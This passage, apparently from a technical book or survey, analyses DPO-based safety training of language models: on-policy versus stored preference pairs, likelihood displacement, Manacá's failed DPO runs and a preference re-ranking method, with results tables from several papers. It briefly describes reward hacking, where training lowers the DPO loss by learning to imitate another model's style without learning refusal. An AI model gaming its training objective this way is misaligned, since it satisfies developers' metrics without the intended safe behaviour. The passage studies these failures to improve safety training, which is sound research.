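because the two reference probabilities are equal and cancel. The loss is zero, its lowest possible value, whenever b = 0 and a is positive. A policy that gives y₁ 10% of the time and y₃ 90% of the time therefore has a perfect loss, although nobody compared y₃ with anything. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) restates the example in general form: y₃ can take any share of the probability short of all of it.

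The problem also arises without the artificial assumption that a reference probability is exactly zero. Suppose that a dataset for the identity-card request compares only the helpful refusal (A) with the curt refusal (B). At β = 1, the optimal policy from the earlier table gives A 43% of the time, B 31%, the vague hints (C) 17% and the instructions (D) 9%. A policy that gives A 5.8% of the time, B 4.2% and D 90% has the same loss, because the ratio of A to B is the same. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove this for any policy that minimises the loss. One can shrink the probabilities of all the compared responses by a common factor and divide the rest among the other responses in any proportions without changing the loss.

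In reinforcement learning, the KL penalty prevents this because the policy generates responses during training and the penalty applies to whatever it generates. In DPO, the loss uses the reference model only on the recorded responses, so it does not penalise moving probability to other responses. Xu and colleagues prove that every policy reachable by fitting a reward model and optimising it with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, also minimises the DPO loss, but some policies that minimise the DPO loss cannot be reached this way.

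These results describe the many minima of the loss, and training need not reach the worst of them. If responses had nothing in common, a DPO update would leave the probability of an uncompared response roughly unchanged. In the example, D would stay near 40%, which is already bad. Real responses share words and depend on the same weights, so an update on one pair also changes the probabilities of other responses. Xu and colleagues trained small networks on a toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses, using only some of the possible comparisons. DPO raised the probability of one uncompared response from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO, starting from the same comparisons, learned the best policy.

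This is a reason to train on the model's own responses. If the model writes D 40% of the time, 87% of four-response samples will contain it, and DPO can then make it less likely. Sampling finds harmful responses in proportion to how often users would get them. A dataset from another source may be full of harmful responses that this model would never write and lack the ones it does write.

### Stored and fresh pairs on SafeRLHF

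Xu and colleagues also tested the effect on real safety data. They started with a Llama-2-7B model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, and trained it on SafeRLHF, a smaller forerunner of PKU-SafeRLHF. They scored the results with evaluation models from the dataset's creators, which were not used in training. Helpfulness scores are relative to Beaver, a model from the same creators.

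| Training | Safety rate | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca only | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO from the Alpaca model | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after extra fine-tuning on SafeRLHF's safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 86.7% | −3.22 |
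| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 99.7% | −3.27 |
| Iterative DPO, round 4 | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO from the Alpaca model | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO after the extra fine-tuning | 99.6% | 4.47 |

DPO on the stored pairs raised the safety rate to only 55.4%. Fine-tuning the model on the dataset's safe responses before DPO, which moved it closer to the data, added 16.4 points. Xu and colleagues attribute the gain to the smaller distribution shift, but fine-tuning on safe responses is also safety training. Elsewhere they report a safety rate of 52.1% for a fine-tuned Llama-2 model. If that is the same model they used as the starting point for DPO, the fine-tuning alone gained 10.5 of the 16.4 points, and only about six came from DPO working better afterwards.

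Removing pairs whose two responses had the same safety label added another 24 points, more than the fine-tuning added, and required no new responses. But helpfulness collapsed, because the pairs of two safe responses had taught the model to be helpful.

For iterative DPO, the team sampled new responses from the fine-tuned model, labelled them with a learned reward model, ran DPO, and repeated the process with the latest model as both the sampler and the reference. One round gave a safety rate of 86.7%, 15 points higher than DPO on the unfiltered stored pairs. Part of that difference may come from the labels, because the reward model replaced the human annotators. DPO on the filtered stored pairs did better than one round, at 95.8%. By the second round, the safety rate matched PPO's, but helpfulness stayed lower and was 4.65 points below PPO's after four rounds, so the policy had become safe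 largely by giving less useful answers. The pattern was similar with the first Llama model, where iterative DPO reached 100% safety with helpfulness of −2.79, and PPO reached 98.6% with helpfulness of 0.66.

### Why a second round helps

In their study of sampling quality, Kim and colleagues work out which responses gain probability in a single DPO update. A response gains probability if its true chance of being preferred to the responses it is paired with in the data is higher than the chance implied by the current policy, and loses probability if it is lower. At the start of a DPO round the policy equals the reference model, so every implied chance is 50%. A response therefore becomes more likely if it would be preferred in more than half of its comparisons, however bad it is in absolute terms.

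In the identity-card example, the vague hints in C beat the instructions in D 73% of the time, so a stored dataset that only compared C with D would make hints more common. If the opponents come from the reference model, C meets D 40% of the time, another copy of C 30%, B 20% and A 10%, and wins about 51% of comparisons. The first update would therefore make hints slightly more likely. Suppose the policy nevertheless reaches the optimum for β = 1. Fresh samples now consist mostly of refusals, so C wins only 28% of its comparisons and the next round makes hints less likely. The stored pairs from the first round would not have reduced hints, because C's opponents in them were so poor.

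The same paper also studies best-of-n sampling in a simplified model where the right response is a single number. Using the best of several samples as the chosen response gives DPO a stronger training signal than picking two responses at random, provided the policy is still far from its target. The advantage fades as the policy gets closer. The gains in a test with a real language model were modest. Kim and colleagues replaced the chosen responses in a general dataset with the policy's own best samples, and the resulting model beat the one trained on the original data in 52.7% of comparisons. A second round raised this to 58.6%.

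*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much data each approach needs. The analysis relies on coverage, which is how well the responses in the data represent those the ideal policy would give. The paper's coverage number C is at most the largest ratio of a response's probability under the ideal policy to its probability in the data. In the example, A has the largest ratio, about 4.3, because the ideal policy gives it 43% of the time and the reference model gives it 10% of the time. If the data came from another model that gave A only once in a thousand responses, the ratio would be about 430.

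With stored data, the number of pairs needed to reach an error of ε grows as C/ε², while with fresh batches from the current policy it grows as C · log(1/ε), as long as each batch is large enough. Making the error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many stored pairs, but only a fixed number of additional fresh batches, because each update improves the coverage of the next batch. The proof assumes that the log-probabilities are a linear function of fixed features and that labels always follow the true Bradley–Terry probabilities. A safety developer has no guarantee that either assumption holds, and a reward model's mistakes would carry over from round to round.

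### Seven ways of making safety pairs

*More is Less* (Wang, Chen et al., 2025) directly compared sources of safety data, using six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Each model went through supervised fine-tuning on 50,000 general examples and 50,000 from PKU-SafeRLHF, then DPO at β = 0.1 on 10,000 preference pairs. The prompts in these pairs came from SafeRLHF and were the same for every source, so only the responses differed.

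In one version, the model wrote several responses to each prompt and a reward model picked the best and worst, much as in RS-DPO. Two others applied the same selection to pooled responses, one from six small models and the other from eleven models, including GPT-4o and four larger open models. A fourth used the dataset's original pairs with their human labels. The last three used no judge. They took the chosen response from GPT-4o, a larger open model or the dataset's human-preferred responses, and used the model's own response as the rejected one.

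The trained models then answered 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The table shows the ASR in per cent.

| Source of the pairs | Llama-2 | Llama-3.1 | Mistral v0.1 | Mistral v0.3 | Qwen2 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own responses, picked by reward model | 10 | 16 | 1 | 3 | 27 | 29 |
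| Pool of eleven models, picked by reward model | 25 | 30 | 4 | 5 | 30 | 39 |
| Pool of six models, picked by reward model | 39 | 26 | 3 | 17 | 45 | 40 |
| Original human-labelled pairs | 22 | 27 | 4 | 25 | 35 | 41 |
| Larger model's response over own | 47 | 50 | 33 | 62 | 69 | 68 |
| GPT-4o's response over own | 53 | 56 | 30 | 52 | 66 | 66 |
| Human-chosen response over own | 51 | 64 | 31 | 56 | 69 | 68 |

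Self-generated pairs gave the lowest ASR for all six models. With only 100 requests, a rate near 50% has a standard error of five points, so some of the smaller gaps, such as 27% against 30% for Qwen2, could be noise. The gap between the top four rows and the bottom three is far too large to be noise. A repeat with prompts from HH-RLHF gave a similar pattern. The results table omits the models before DPO, so it is unclear whether the worst pairs made the models less safe or only failed to improve them.

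When Wang and colleagues made pairs in the same ways from general prompts, the source of the responses hardly mattered, and each model's average accuracy on five common benchmarks varied by at most two points. They conclude that the problem is specific to safety. But the benchmarks are a weak test of this because they mainly measure whether a model can pick the right answer from several, and DPO could change the model's writing considerably without affecting that.

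### Telling the two responses apart

To explain the failures, Wang and colleagues examined how easily a simple linear classifier could tell chosen responses from rejected ones. The classifier represents each response as a vector v and computes σ(w · v + b), where the weights w and the constant b are fitted so that chosen responses score close to 1 and rejected ones close to 0. If this works almost perfectly, the data are nearly linearly separable, meaning that a single weighted sum of features is enough to predict the label.

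With GPT-4o's responses as chosen and the model's own as rejected, the scores clustered at 1 and 0 with hardly any overlap, whereas the scores for self-generated pairs overlapped considerably. The DPO loss accordingly fell to nearly zero within the first few steps for the GPT-4o pairs but declined slowly for the self-generated ones.

The DPO formula suggests why a fast fall in the loss could be harmful. The size of each update is proportional to σ(−m), where m is the margin by which the policy already favours the chosen response. At a margin of 5, updates are less than 2% of their initial size. If the policy can reach that margin by making GPT-4o's style more likely than its own, almost no signal is left for learning to refuse. Wang and colleagues describe this as a form of reward hacking, in which training satisfies the objective without achieving its purpose.

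Across the six models and all the datasets, ASR was lowest at moderate separability. Wang and colleagues suggest that when separability was very low, the two responses may have differed too little in safety, or the labels may have contradicted one another. This is plausible, but it rests on a correlation. The datasets also differ in the source and quality of their responses and the reliability of their labels, and any of these could affect both separability and safety.

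The team tried to find the features that gave the labels away. They used pairs of human-chosen and self-generated responses, with a starting ASR of 51%, and controlled for one difference at a time:

- Matching the average lengths of chosen and rejected responses gave an ASR of 49%.
- Removing formatting leftovers, such as speaker labels and bullet marks, gave 60%.
- Keeping only pairs with equal scores for relevance to the prompt gave 53%.

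None of these changes helped, and with 100 requests even the rise to 60% could be due to chance. Each control removed only one clue, so vocabulary and phrasing would probably still have been enough to identify the author. The controls therefore show that length, formatting and relevance are not individually responsible, but they don't show whether separability is the cause.

### The model's own responses, or a single source?

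The human-labelled pairs fit poorly with Wang and colleagues' interpretation of their results, that models learn safety best from their own outputs. Other models wrote both responses in each pair, so the pairs are entirely off-policy. Yet they gave all six models a lower ASR than the three sets that paired an outside response with the model's own, and did about as well as the two pools.

In the comparison with the human-chosen set, both sets use the dataset's preferred response as the chosen one and differ only in the rejected response, which comes either from the dataset or from the model in training. Using the model's own response makes the data more on-policy, but ASR rose from 22% to 51% for Llama-2, from 4% to 31% for Mistral v0.1, and by at least 27 points for every model. This is also evidence against a rival explanation in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), which found that the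 quality of the chosen response matters most and that of the rejected one much less. That may well hold for general tasks, but here ASR rose even though the chosen responses were the same.

A better explanation is that training goes wrong when a response's source predicts its label. In the three worst sets, the model's own response is always the rejected one, so the model can minimise the loss by learning to write less like itself. In the human-labelled pairs, both responses come from similar models, and the source is a weak predictor of which was chosen. In the pools, any model's response can be chosen or rejected, although those from better models are presumably chosen more often. The Olmo 3 pairs, which match a large model's response against a small model's, have the same weakness as the three worst sets, and training on them made the model more sycophantic. The Egida dataset, discussed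 later, also mixes sources but produced safer models, so mixed sources are not always harmful.

Wrong labels may also have contributed. In SafeRLHF, the human-chosen response is only the better of two and can itself be harmful. The models had already learned from 50,000 safety examples, so some of their own responses must have been refusals. Labelling these as rejected without checking them would teach a model to comply. This could explain why the human-chosen responses left the models so compliant here, while Bilibili's human-written ones, which were all refusals, made its model refuse too much. GPT-4o's responses were probably safe more often, but many of those pairs would then have contained two refusals. Wang and colleagues also describe versions in which a reward model re-judged the GPT-4o and larger-model pairs. Results for those versions would help to separate the effect of bad labels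 from that of mismatched authors, but their full safety table doesn't include them.

The model's own responses still matter. When the same reward model selected the responses, the model's own gave an average ASR of 14%, compared with 22% for those from the pool of eleven models. Outside safety, *CroCo* (2026), a paper on training multilingual models, repeated its DPO experiments on EuroLLM-9B with responses from a different model, Aya-3B. The gains over the starting model were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero, whereas EuroLLM's own responses had brought improvements in 10 of 14 settings.

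Training a model on responses from another source can also damage its other abilities. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), a study of safety training for reasoning models, data from a Qwen3 model reduced a DeepSeek model's harmfulness score by 14.3 points. But training on another family's data consistently weakened reasoning, and Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points on reasoning when trained on data from a DeepSeek model.

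### What the AdvBench test measured

*More is Less* describes its evaluation as a jailbreaking test, but the requests appear to have contained no attack text. Wang and colleagues used the first 100 AdvBench entries, and their worked example is an openly harmful request for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities. The ASR in the table therefore measures how often models responded unsafely to plain requests, and is weak evidence of how well they resist attacks. The evaluation also included no harmless prompts, so it could not detect over-refusal.

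The paper's second metric, keyword ASR, counts an attack as successful whenever the response lacks stock refusal phrases, and its results are very different. For the Llama-2 model trained on its own responses, keyword ASR is 66%, compared with 10% from GPT-4o. On this metric, the pool of eleven models comes first or joint first for every model, and self-generated pairs lose their clear lead.

GPT-4o's average scores suggest that the disagreement comes mostly from errors in the keyword metric. The Llama-2 model's answers averaged 1.88 on the five-point scale. If 10% of them scored 5, the rest averaged about 1.5, which is hard to reconcile with the model complying with two-thirds of the requests. In the paper's example, this model refuses by calling the instruction inappropriate for the platform and citing its terms of service, which a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" could easily miss.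 The three worst sets do badly on both metrics, with average keyword ASRs of 77% to 86%, so the evidence against them is strong. The evidence for preferring self-generated pairs to a well-filtered pool depends on GPT-4o being a reliable judge.

### When self-generated pairs backfire

*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) reports an experiment in which training models on their own responses made them much less safe. The researchers sampled two responses to each unsafe prompt from SORRY-Bench, a safety benchmark, and used a judge model to label them as refusals or non-refusals. They preferred refusals to non-refusals and used a reward model to break ties. After DPO on these pairs, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops on unseen prompts were similar. Refusal was the only training goal, so a trade-off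 between safety and helpfulness does not explain the drops.

The cause was a lack of contrast. Both models already refused most of the requests, and for more than 70% of prompts both samples were refusals. DPO then had to make one refusal less likely than another. When two responses have similar internal representations, pushing one down drags the other down with it, and the lost probability has to go somewhere else. Here it went to compliance. The paper calls the fall in the chosen response's probability likelihood displacement, and predicts it from a score based on hidden states:

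CHES = H_c · H_r − H_c · H_c

H_c is the sum of the hidden states over the tokens of the chosen response, and H_r is the same sum for the rejected one. A high score means the model represents the two responses similarly. For safety data, the researchers adjusted the score for length and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. Training on these pairs with DPO raised refusal rates. Adding a term to the loss that directly favours the chosen response, as Meta did for Llama 3, also prevented the drop, but improved refusal less.

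The same experiment included human-labelled pairs from a varied set of other models. These off-policy pairs did not lower the refusal rate. Xu and colleagues gained 24 points by removing pairs with equal safety labels. Together, these results suggest that a clear difference in safety between the two responses can matter more than which model wrote them.

Recent practice partly reflects this. For the safety data in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, the team sampled four responses per prompt from the model and had a judge score their safety from 1 to 5. They kept a pair only if the best response scored at least 4 and the worst scored at least one point lower. They also dropped pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, so that length would not predict the label. The one-point gap is lenient, since it admits a pair of refusals scored 5 and 4.

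Self-generated pairs can also fail for the opposite reason, when the model hardly ever produces the desired behaviour. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) compared training on a model's own responses with training on stored ones from a general dataset, using the same reward model to label both. They measured win rate, which is how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to reference answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate rose by 9.5 points with its own responses and 3.1 with stored ones. Zephyr, a weaker starting model, gained more from stored responses (12.7 points) than from its own (5.6). After that first round on stored responses, the order reversed, and Zephyr gained 12.5 points from its own responses but only 3.0 from more stored ones. Phi-2, the smallest model, got slightly worse when it trained on its own responses first.

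Sun and colleagues propose that alignment has two stages, in which a model first needs varied examples to learn what people prefer and only then benefits from refining its own good responses. They tested this on helpfulness, but the idea also applies to safety, because a model that almost never refuses has few refusals of its own to learn from.

### Perfect training scores and unchanged behaviour

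The Manacá project, from Brazil's National Laboratory for Scientific Computing, encountered an extreme version of this problem. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes three failed attempts to make a 1.7-billion-parameter Portuguese model safer through DPO. Two used preference pairs from outside sources, including one with about 28,400 pairs. The other used pairs of the model's own responses, with a good refusal as chosen and a harmful answer as rejected. These pairs should have been close to ideal, because both responses came from the same model and differed clearly in safety.

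Training looked successful by the usual measures. After 153 steps at β = 0.1, the policy ranked almost every pair correctly, with an average margin of 1.03. Yet the model refused none of 16 harmful requests held out from training. According to the model card that menezesbruno posted for *Manacá-1B-Instruct*, the first version of the model, its responses did not change even on the training prompts.

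The margin can be large while a particular refusal remains practically impossible, because the margin measures change from the reference model. At β = 0.1, a margin of 1.03 means that the chosen response has become about 30,000 times more likely relative to the rejected one than it was under the reference model. Most of this change came from the chosen responses, whose probability rose by a factor of about 5,000. After that increase, a refusal that had a probability of one in a trillion before training would still come up only once in 200 million responses.

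Menezes and colleagues add that DPO computes these probabilities along a fixed text, as if the model had already written all the tokens before each one. Training can therefore make the model much better at continuing a refusal without making it more likely to start one. The first few tokens of the response largely decide whether the model complies with a request.

This was a small experiment, and longer training or a higher learning rate might have worked. With only 16 requests, the result is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 17%. The experiment still shows that a near-perfect margin and ranking accuracy are not evidence of safer behaviour, and that developers need to test the responses a model actually generates.

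Supervised fine-tuning on refusals, mixed with harmless requests and general data, worked for Manacá. This training directly raises the probability of a refusal's first tokens. In the first version of the model, it increased refusals of held-out harmful requests from 0% to 75%, while refusals of harmless ones rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. The second version refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones.

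## Re-ranking stored pairs instead of sampling new ones

Fresh samples keep preference data in line with what the policy now writes, but the developer has to generate and score new responses throughout training. Deng and colleagues try to get the same benefit from responses sampled once, at the start. They set out the argument in the revised version of their paper, *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (Deng, Bai and colleagues, 2025). It has three premises:

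1. The optimal policy is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled, so only the reward distinguishes the two.
2. During DPO, the content that the policy produces stays roughly the same, and what changes is mainly how it ranks those responses.
3. A cheap reward model can track that ranking.

If all three premises hold, the responses sampled at the start still represent what the policy would write later, and only their ranking goes out of date. Re-ranking them could then replace sampling new ones. The formula in the first premise is exact, as shown earlier. Deng and colleagues present the second premise as a hypothesis.

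### The training procedure

The method starts with a reward model that scores a response's safety from the policy's own hidden states. Training then goes as follows:

1. Sample N responses from the policy for each safety-related prompt.
2. Score them and form pairs, with the higher-scoring response as chosen.
3. For each pair in a training batch, compute the scores R_c and R_r of the chosen and rejected responses and convert them to a label confidence.
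4. Update the policy with a conservative version of the DPO loss that uses this confidence.
5. Update the reward model on the same batch, because the hidden states it reads change with the policy's weights.

Steps 3 to 5 repeat for every batch, without any new responses. The label confidence is the Bradley–Terry formula with a scaling factor α:

γ = exp(αR_c) / [exp(αR_c) + exp(αR_r)] = σ(α(R_c − R_r))

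The conservative loss comes from a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors. It was meant for datasets in which a small fraction ε of the labels are wrong:

L_ε = (1 − ε) · L(chosen over rejected) + ε · L(rejected over chosen)

Each L is the ordinary DPO loss, with the two responses swapped in the second term. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) shows where the formula comes from. If m is the margin inside the DPO loss, the policy predicts the chosen response with probability σ(m). If a fraction ε of the labels are flipped, the probability of seeing the recorded label is (1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m). The conservative loss is an upper bound on the negative logarithm of that probability. It is also a form of label smoothing, a common way to limit a classifier's overconfidence by training it towards a target slightly below 1.

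Mitchell kept the fixed error rate ε below 0.5, so his loss can weaken a label but never reverse it. Deng and colleagues replace ε with each pair's confidence and drop that limit, so their loss can also reverse labels.

### A worked example

Deng and colleagues use α = 7.5 and β = 1.5. If the reward model gives the chosen response 0.6 and the rejected one 0.4, multiplying the gap of 0.2 by α gives 1.5. σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the loss puts 82% of its weight on the stored order and 18% on the opposite order. If the scores later change to 0.4 and 0.6, the gap becomes −0.2 and the confidence falls to 0.18, so the loss favours the response stored as rejected.

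The slope of the loss with respect to the margin is

dL/dm = σ(m) − γ

Training raises DPO's implicit reward margin m when the policy's own preference σ(m) is below the confidence γ, and lowers it when σ(m) is above γ. The gradient vanishes when the two are equal, at m = α(R_c − R_r), so training pulls the margin towards the scaled reward gap. With a hard label, γ is 1 and the margin has no finite target.

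| Reward gap | Confidence | Target margin | Change in odds of chosen against rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 3.75 | × 12.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 1.5 | × 2.7 |
| 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.15 | × 1.1 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | unchanged |
| −0.2 | 0.18 | −1.5 | × 0.37 |

The last column is exp(target margin / β), the change from the reference model that would satisfy the loss.

The paper is inconsistent about how the confidence enters the loss. Deng and colleagues set ε = γ when describing the procedure, but replace 1 − ε with γ in their convergence analysis. Only the second fits their gradient. With ε = γ, the loss for a pair with a confidence of 0.82 would put 82% of the weight on the wrong order, and the policy would learn to prefer the response that the reward model scored as less safe. Their trained models became safer, so the code presumably uses 1 − ε = γ.

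It is unclear how often a pair reverses. The original order came from the reward model's scores, so every pair starts with confidence above 0.5. A pair reverses only if later changes in the hidden states or the reward model make the gap negative, and step 5 makes this less likely by training the reward model to score the stored chosen response higher. In the published training curves, the reward signal rises gradually, which Deng and colleagues interpret as a stable preference. The gradual rise would also fit a process in which the labels soften at first and then harden, with few reversals. Counting the reversed pairs would distinguish the two explanations.

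*PLC-DPO* (2026), a method for noisy preference data, also estimates during training how likely each label is to be wrong, and it includes a useful check for this kind of self-confirmation. When 20% of the labels were deliberately flipped, the average estimate was 0.47 for flipped pairs and 0.20 for the others. On separate, clean data, the estimates also predicted where an independent reward model would disagree with the labels. A similar test with deliberately reversed safety labels would show whether Deng and colleagues' confidence measure can correct an error that their reward model was trained on.

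### Accurate rewards don't reverse correct labels

A more basic difficulty is that the safety of a response doesn't depend on which policy is being trained. In the identity-card example, vague hints (C) are better than full instructions (D) throughout training, so an accurate reward model would never reverse that pair. In their study of sampling quality, Kim and colleagues found that the stored data still paired hints with worse responses after the policy had begun to refuse. Re-ranking C and D cannot fix that problem, because their order was already right.

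The soft labels can help in another way. If A, B, C and D all appear in the stored sample and training reaches the target margin for every pair, the ratio between any two of their probabilities equals the ratio under the optimal policy, with no further sampling. Hints become more likely relative to instructions and less likely relative to refusals, each by a limited factor. Hard labels would keep pushing the probabilities in every pair further apart. So the best argument for the method depends more on getting the size of each reward gap right than on reversing the order of responses.

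Even perfect gaps give no information about responses outside the sample. Suppose the reference model writes a good refusal once in 1,000 responses, and its reward is 9 higher than that of every other response. At β = 1.5, the optimal policy multiplies the refusal's odds by about 400 and writes it 29% of the time. But a sample of eight responses would include it for only 0.8% of prompts. For the other prompts, re-ranking can only choose among the worse responses.

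Deng and colleagues tested the method on a Llama-2-7B model that they had first trained to be toxic. This model gave unsafe responses 48.2% of the time on average across three benchmarks and two judges. The method lowered this rate only to 44.1%, whereas it lowered the rate of an ordinary fine-tuned Llama-2 from 28.0% to 21.4%. They found that most of the toxic model's best responses still had negative safety scores, so training had little safe behaviour to promote. They accept that their hypothesis becomes less plausible when a policy has to change this much.

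The paper proposes supervised fine-tuning on safe data first. It describes the better model as a fine-tuned variant of the toxic one, but all six of that model's scores are identical to those of the ordinary fine-tuned Llama-2 in the main results. The comparison therefore shows that a better starting point helps, but it probably doesn't show that fine-tuning can repair a model already trained to be toxic.

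### Evidence that the content stays stable

The main evidence for the second premise is a comparison of hazard categories. Llama Guard 2 sorts unsafe responses into categories such as violent crime, hate and privacy violations. Deng and colleagues compared the mix of categories selected by their reward model with the mix selected by a separately trained 7-billion-parameter reward model, at five points up to 1,200 training steps. The mixes were similar, and non-violent crime, the largest category, made up 29% to 41% of unsafe responses throughout.

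They also sampled eight responses per prompt before training and after one epoch (a full pass through the training data). The unsafe-response rate fell from 33.4% to 20.2%. Among unsafe responses, the share involving non-violent crime fell from 40.4% to 32.9% and violent crime from 17.5% to 12.9%, while privacy violations rose from 11.9% to 23.6%. As a share of all responses, non-violent crime halved, from 13.5% to 6.7%, but privacy violations rose slightly, from 4.0% to 4.8%. Unless the prompts differed between the two samples, training greatly reduced some kinds of harm but not privacy violations, so the response distribution changed noticeably even though it is supposed to stay almost the same.

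A stable mix of categories would be weak evidence anyway, because the prompt largely determines the category. An unsafe response to a request for a fake identity card counts as non-violent crime whether it gives a vague hint or a ten-step guide. The categories also cover only unsafe responses, so they cannot show whether the way the policy refuses has changed. A direct test would compare the probabilities the policy gives to a fixed set of responses before and after training, and check how often its new responses resemble the stored ones.

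### Probability that moves outside the pair

Likelihood displacement is a reason to doubt that such a test would show stability. In the refusal experiment from *Unintentional Unalignment*, refusals lost probability to harmful answers that most pairs did not contain.

The same researchers reproduced the effect in a simpler setting, where a model had to indicate in a single token whether it agreed with a statement. They trained on one prompt at a time, with one token as the chosen response and another as the rejected one. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes", an outcome the researchers call catastrophic. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the lost probability mostly went to variants such as a lower-case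 "yes", which they call benign.

This happens because of how a model scores tokens. A token's score is the dot product of its vector with the current hidden state. DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the two tokens are similar, most of what their vectors share cancels out, and the remaining direction may align better with a third token's vector than with either of theirs.

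For example, let "No" be (1, 0.5), "Never" (1.2, −0.5) and "Yes" (−1, 0.8), where the first coordinate represents negation. Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−0.2, 1). The dot product of this direction with "No" is 0.3, with "Never" −0.74, and with "Yes" 1.0. The update raises "No" relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but it raises "Yes" fastest. With enough updates, "Yes" has most of the probability.

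The similarity of the hidden states also matters for whole responses. Training only on pairs of two refusals lowered refusal rates, as did training only on pairs of two non-refusals. This matters for Deng and colleagues' method because sampling several responses from one policy produces many such pairs. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports a related pattern in a small model trained on Anthropic's preference data. Both the chosen and rejected responses became less probable, while probability shifted to outputs in which the model was already confident.

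The conservative loss should reduce the damage. At the start of training the policy's preference is 0.5, so a pair with a reward gap of 0.02 and a confidence of 0.54 gets an update only about 7% as large as under ordinary DPO. If the reward model gives two refusals nearly equal scores, training will hardly push them apart. Because the target is finite, updates on a pair also eventually stop. But this protection depends on the reward model giving similar scores to equally good responses, and the loss still does not constrain which responses outside the pair gain probability. Deng and colleagues' published curves track margins and losses, which can improve while both responses in a pair lose probability.

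### Whether the ranking changes

The second premise also assumes that DPO changes how the policy ranks responses. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* by measuring ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model gives the chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Most of the preference-trained models they examined scored below 60% on common datasets. On one of these datasets, four models, including Llama-2-7B-Chat, scored 53% to 54% with probabilities adjusted for response length and 40% to 42% without the adjustment.

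Chen and colleagues also tracked the rankings during DPO on HH-RLHF. When a 2.8-billion-parameter model reached its lowest validation loss, it had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. The loss had fallen mainly because the model widened its margins on pairs it already ranked correctly. The model corrected far more of the wrongly ranked pairs only after it had begun to overfit.

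As in the Manacá experiments, the reason is that DPO's reward measures change relative to the reference model, not the policy's actual probabilities. Suppose the rejected response is e^c times as probable as the chosen one under the reference model. The policy then ranks the pair correctly only once the margin m reaches βc. In Deng and colleagues' method, m settles at 7.5 times the reward gap, so the gap must be at least 0.2c.

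For the helpful refusal (A) and the instructions (D), the reference probabilities are 10% and 40%, so c is log 4, about 1.39. The reward gap must therefore reach 0.28, a confidence of 0.89. With a gap of 0.2, perfect training changes the odds of A against D from 1:4 to 2.7:4, so the instructions remain more likely. Longer responses can need far larger gaps. If the rejected response is 10% more probable per token over 100 tokens, c is about 9.5 and the gap must reach 1.9.

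Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, make the same point about the optimal policy. If the reference model favours the worse response strongly enough, the policy with the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence still ranks that response higher. They conclude that DPO's equivalence to reinforcement learning depends on the optimal policy preferring the better response, and they add a constraint to enforce that preference. This seems too strong, because DPO's derivation uses only the difference between two rewards and holds whichever response is more probable. Chen and colleagues derive the same optimum for DPO and reinforcement learning when the labels reflect the true preference probabilities. Because that optimum can still rank a worse response higher, the "re-ranking" in the first premise cannot mean that the optimal policy sorts responses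 by reward.

The choice of β makes it hard to satisfy both halves of the second premise. At β = 1.5, a reward gap of 0.2 changes the relative odds by a factor of 2.7, which helps keep the policy's content stable but leaves many rankings unchanged. At β = 0.1, the same gap would change the odds by a factor of about 3.3 million. Most rankings could then change, but the policy could also move much further from the stored responses.

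Low ranking accuracy doesn't prove that a model is unsafe. Chen and colleagues do not recommend it as a measure of quality, and in their experiments it rose with win rate only while the model stayed close to the reference. Safety depends on the total probability of all refusals compared with that of all harmful answers. A model may refuse most of the time even if one short harmful reply is more probable than any single long refusal. However, Chen and colleagues' results show that a rising DPO reward, one of the measures Deng and colleagues monitored, is poor evidence that the policy's own ranking has changed.

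### Smoothing every label by the same amount

Ordinary conservative DPO uses one value of ε for the whole dataset. At ε = 0.1, every pair has a target margin of log 9, about 2.2, whether it contrasts a refusal with harmful instructions or one refusal with another. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) calls such methods global corrections and distinguishes them from methods that judge each comparison separately. Deng and colleagues' method is of the second kind. They tried fixed confidences of 0.8 and 0.9, but these produced more partial refusals on XSTest than the changing confidence did.

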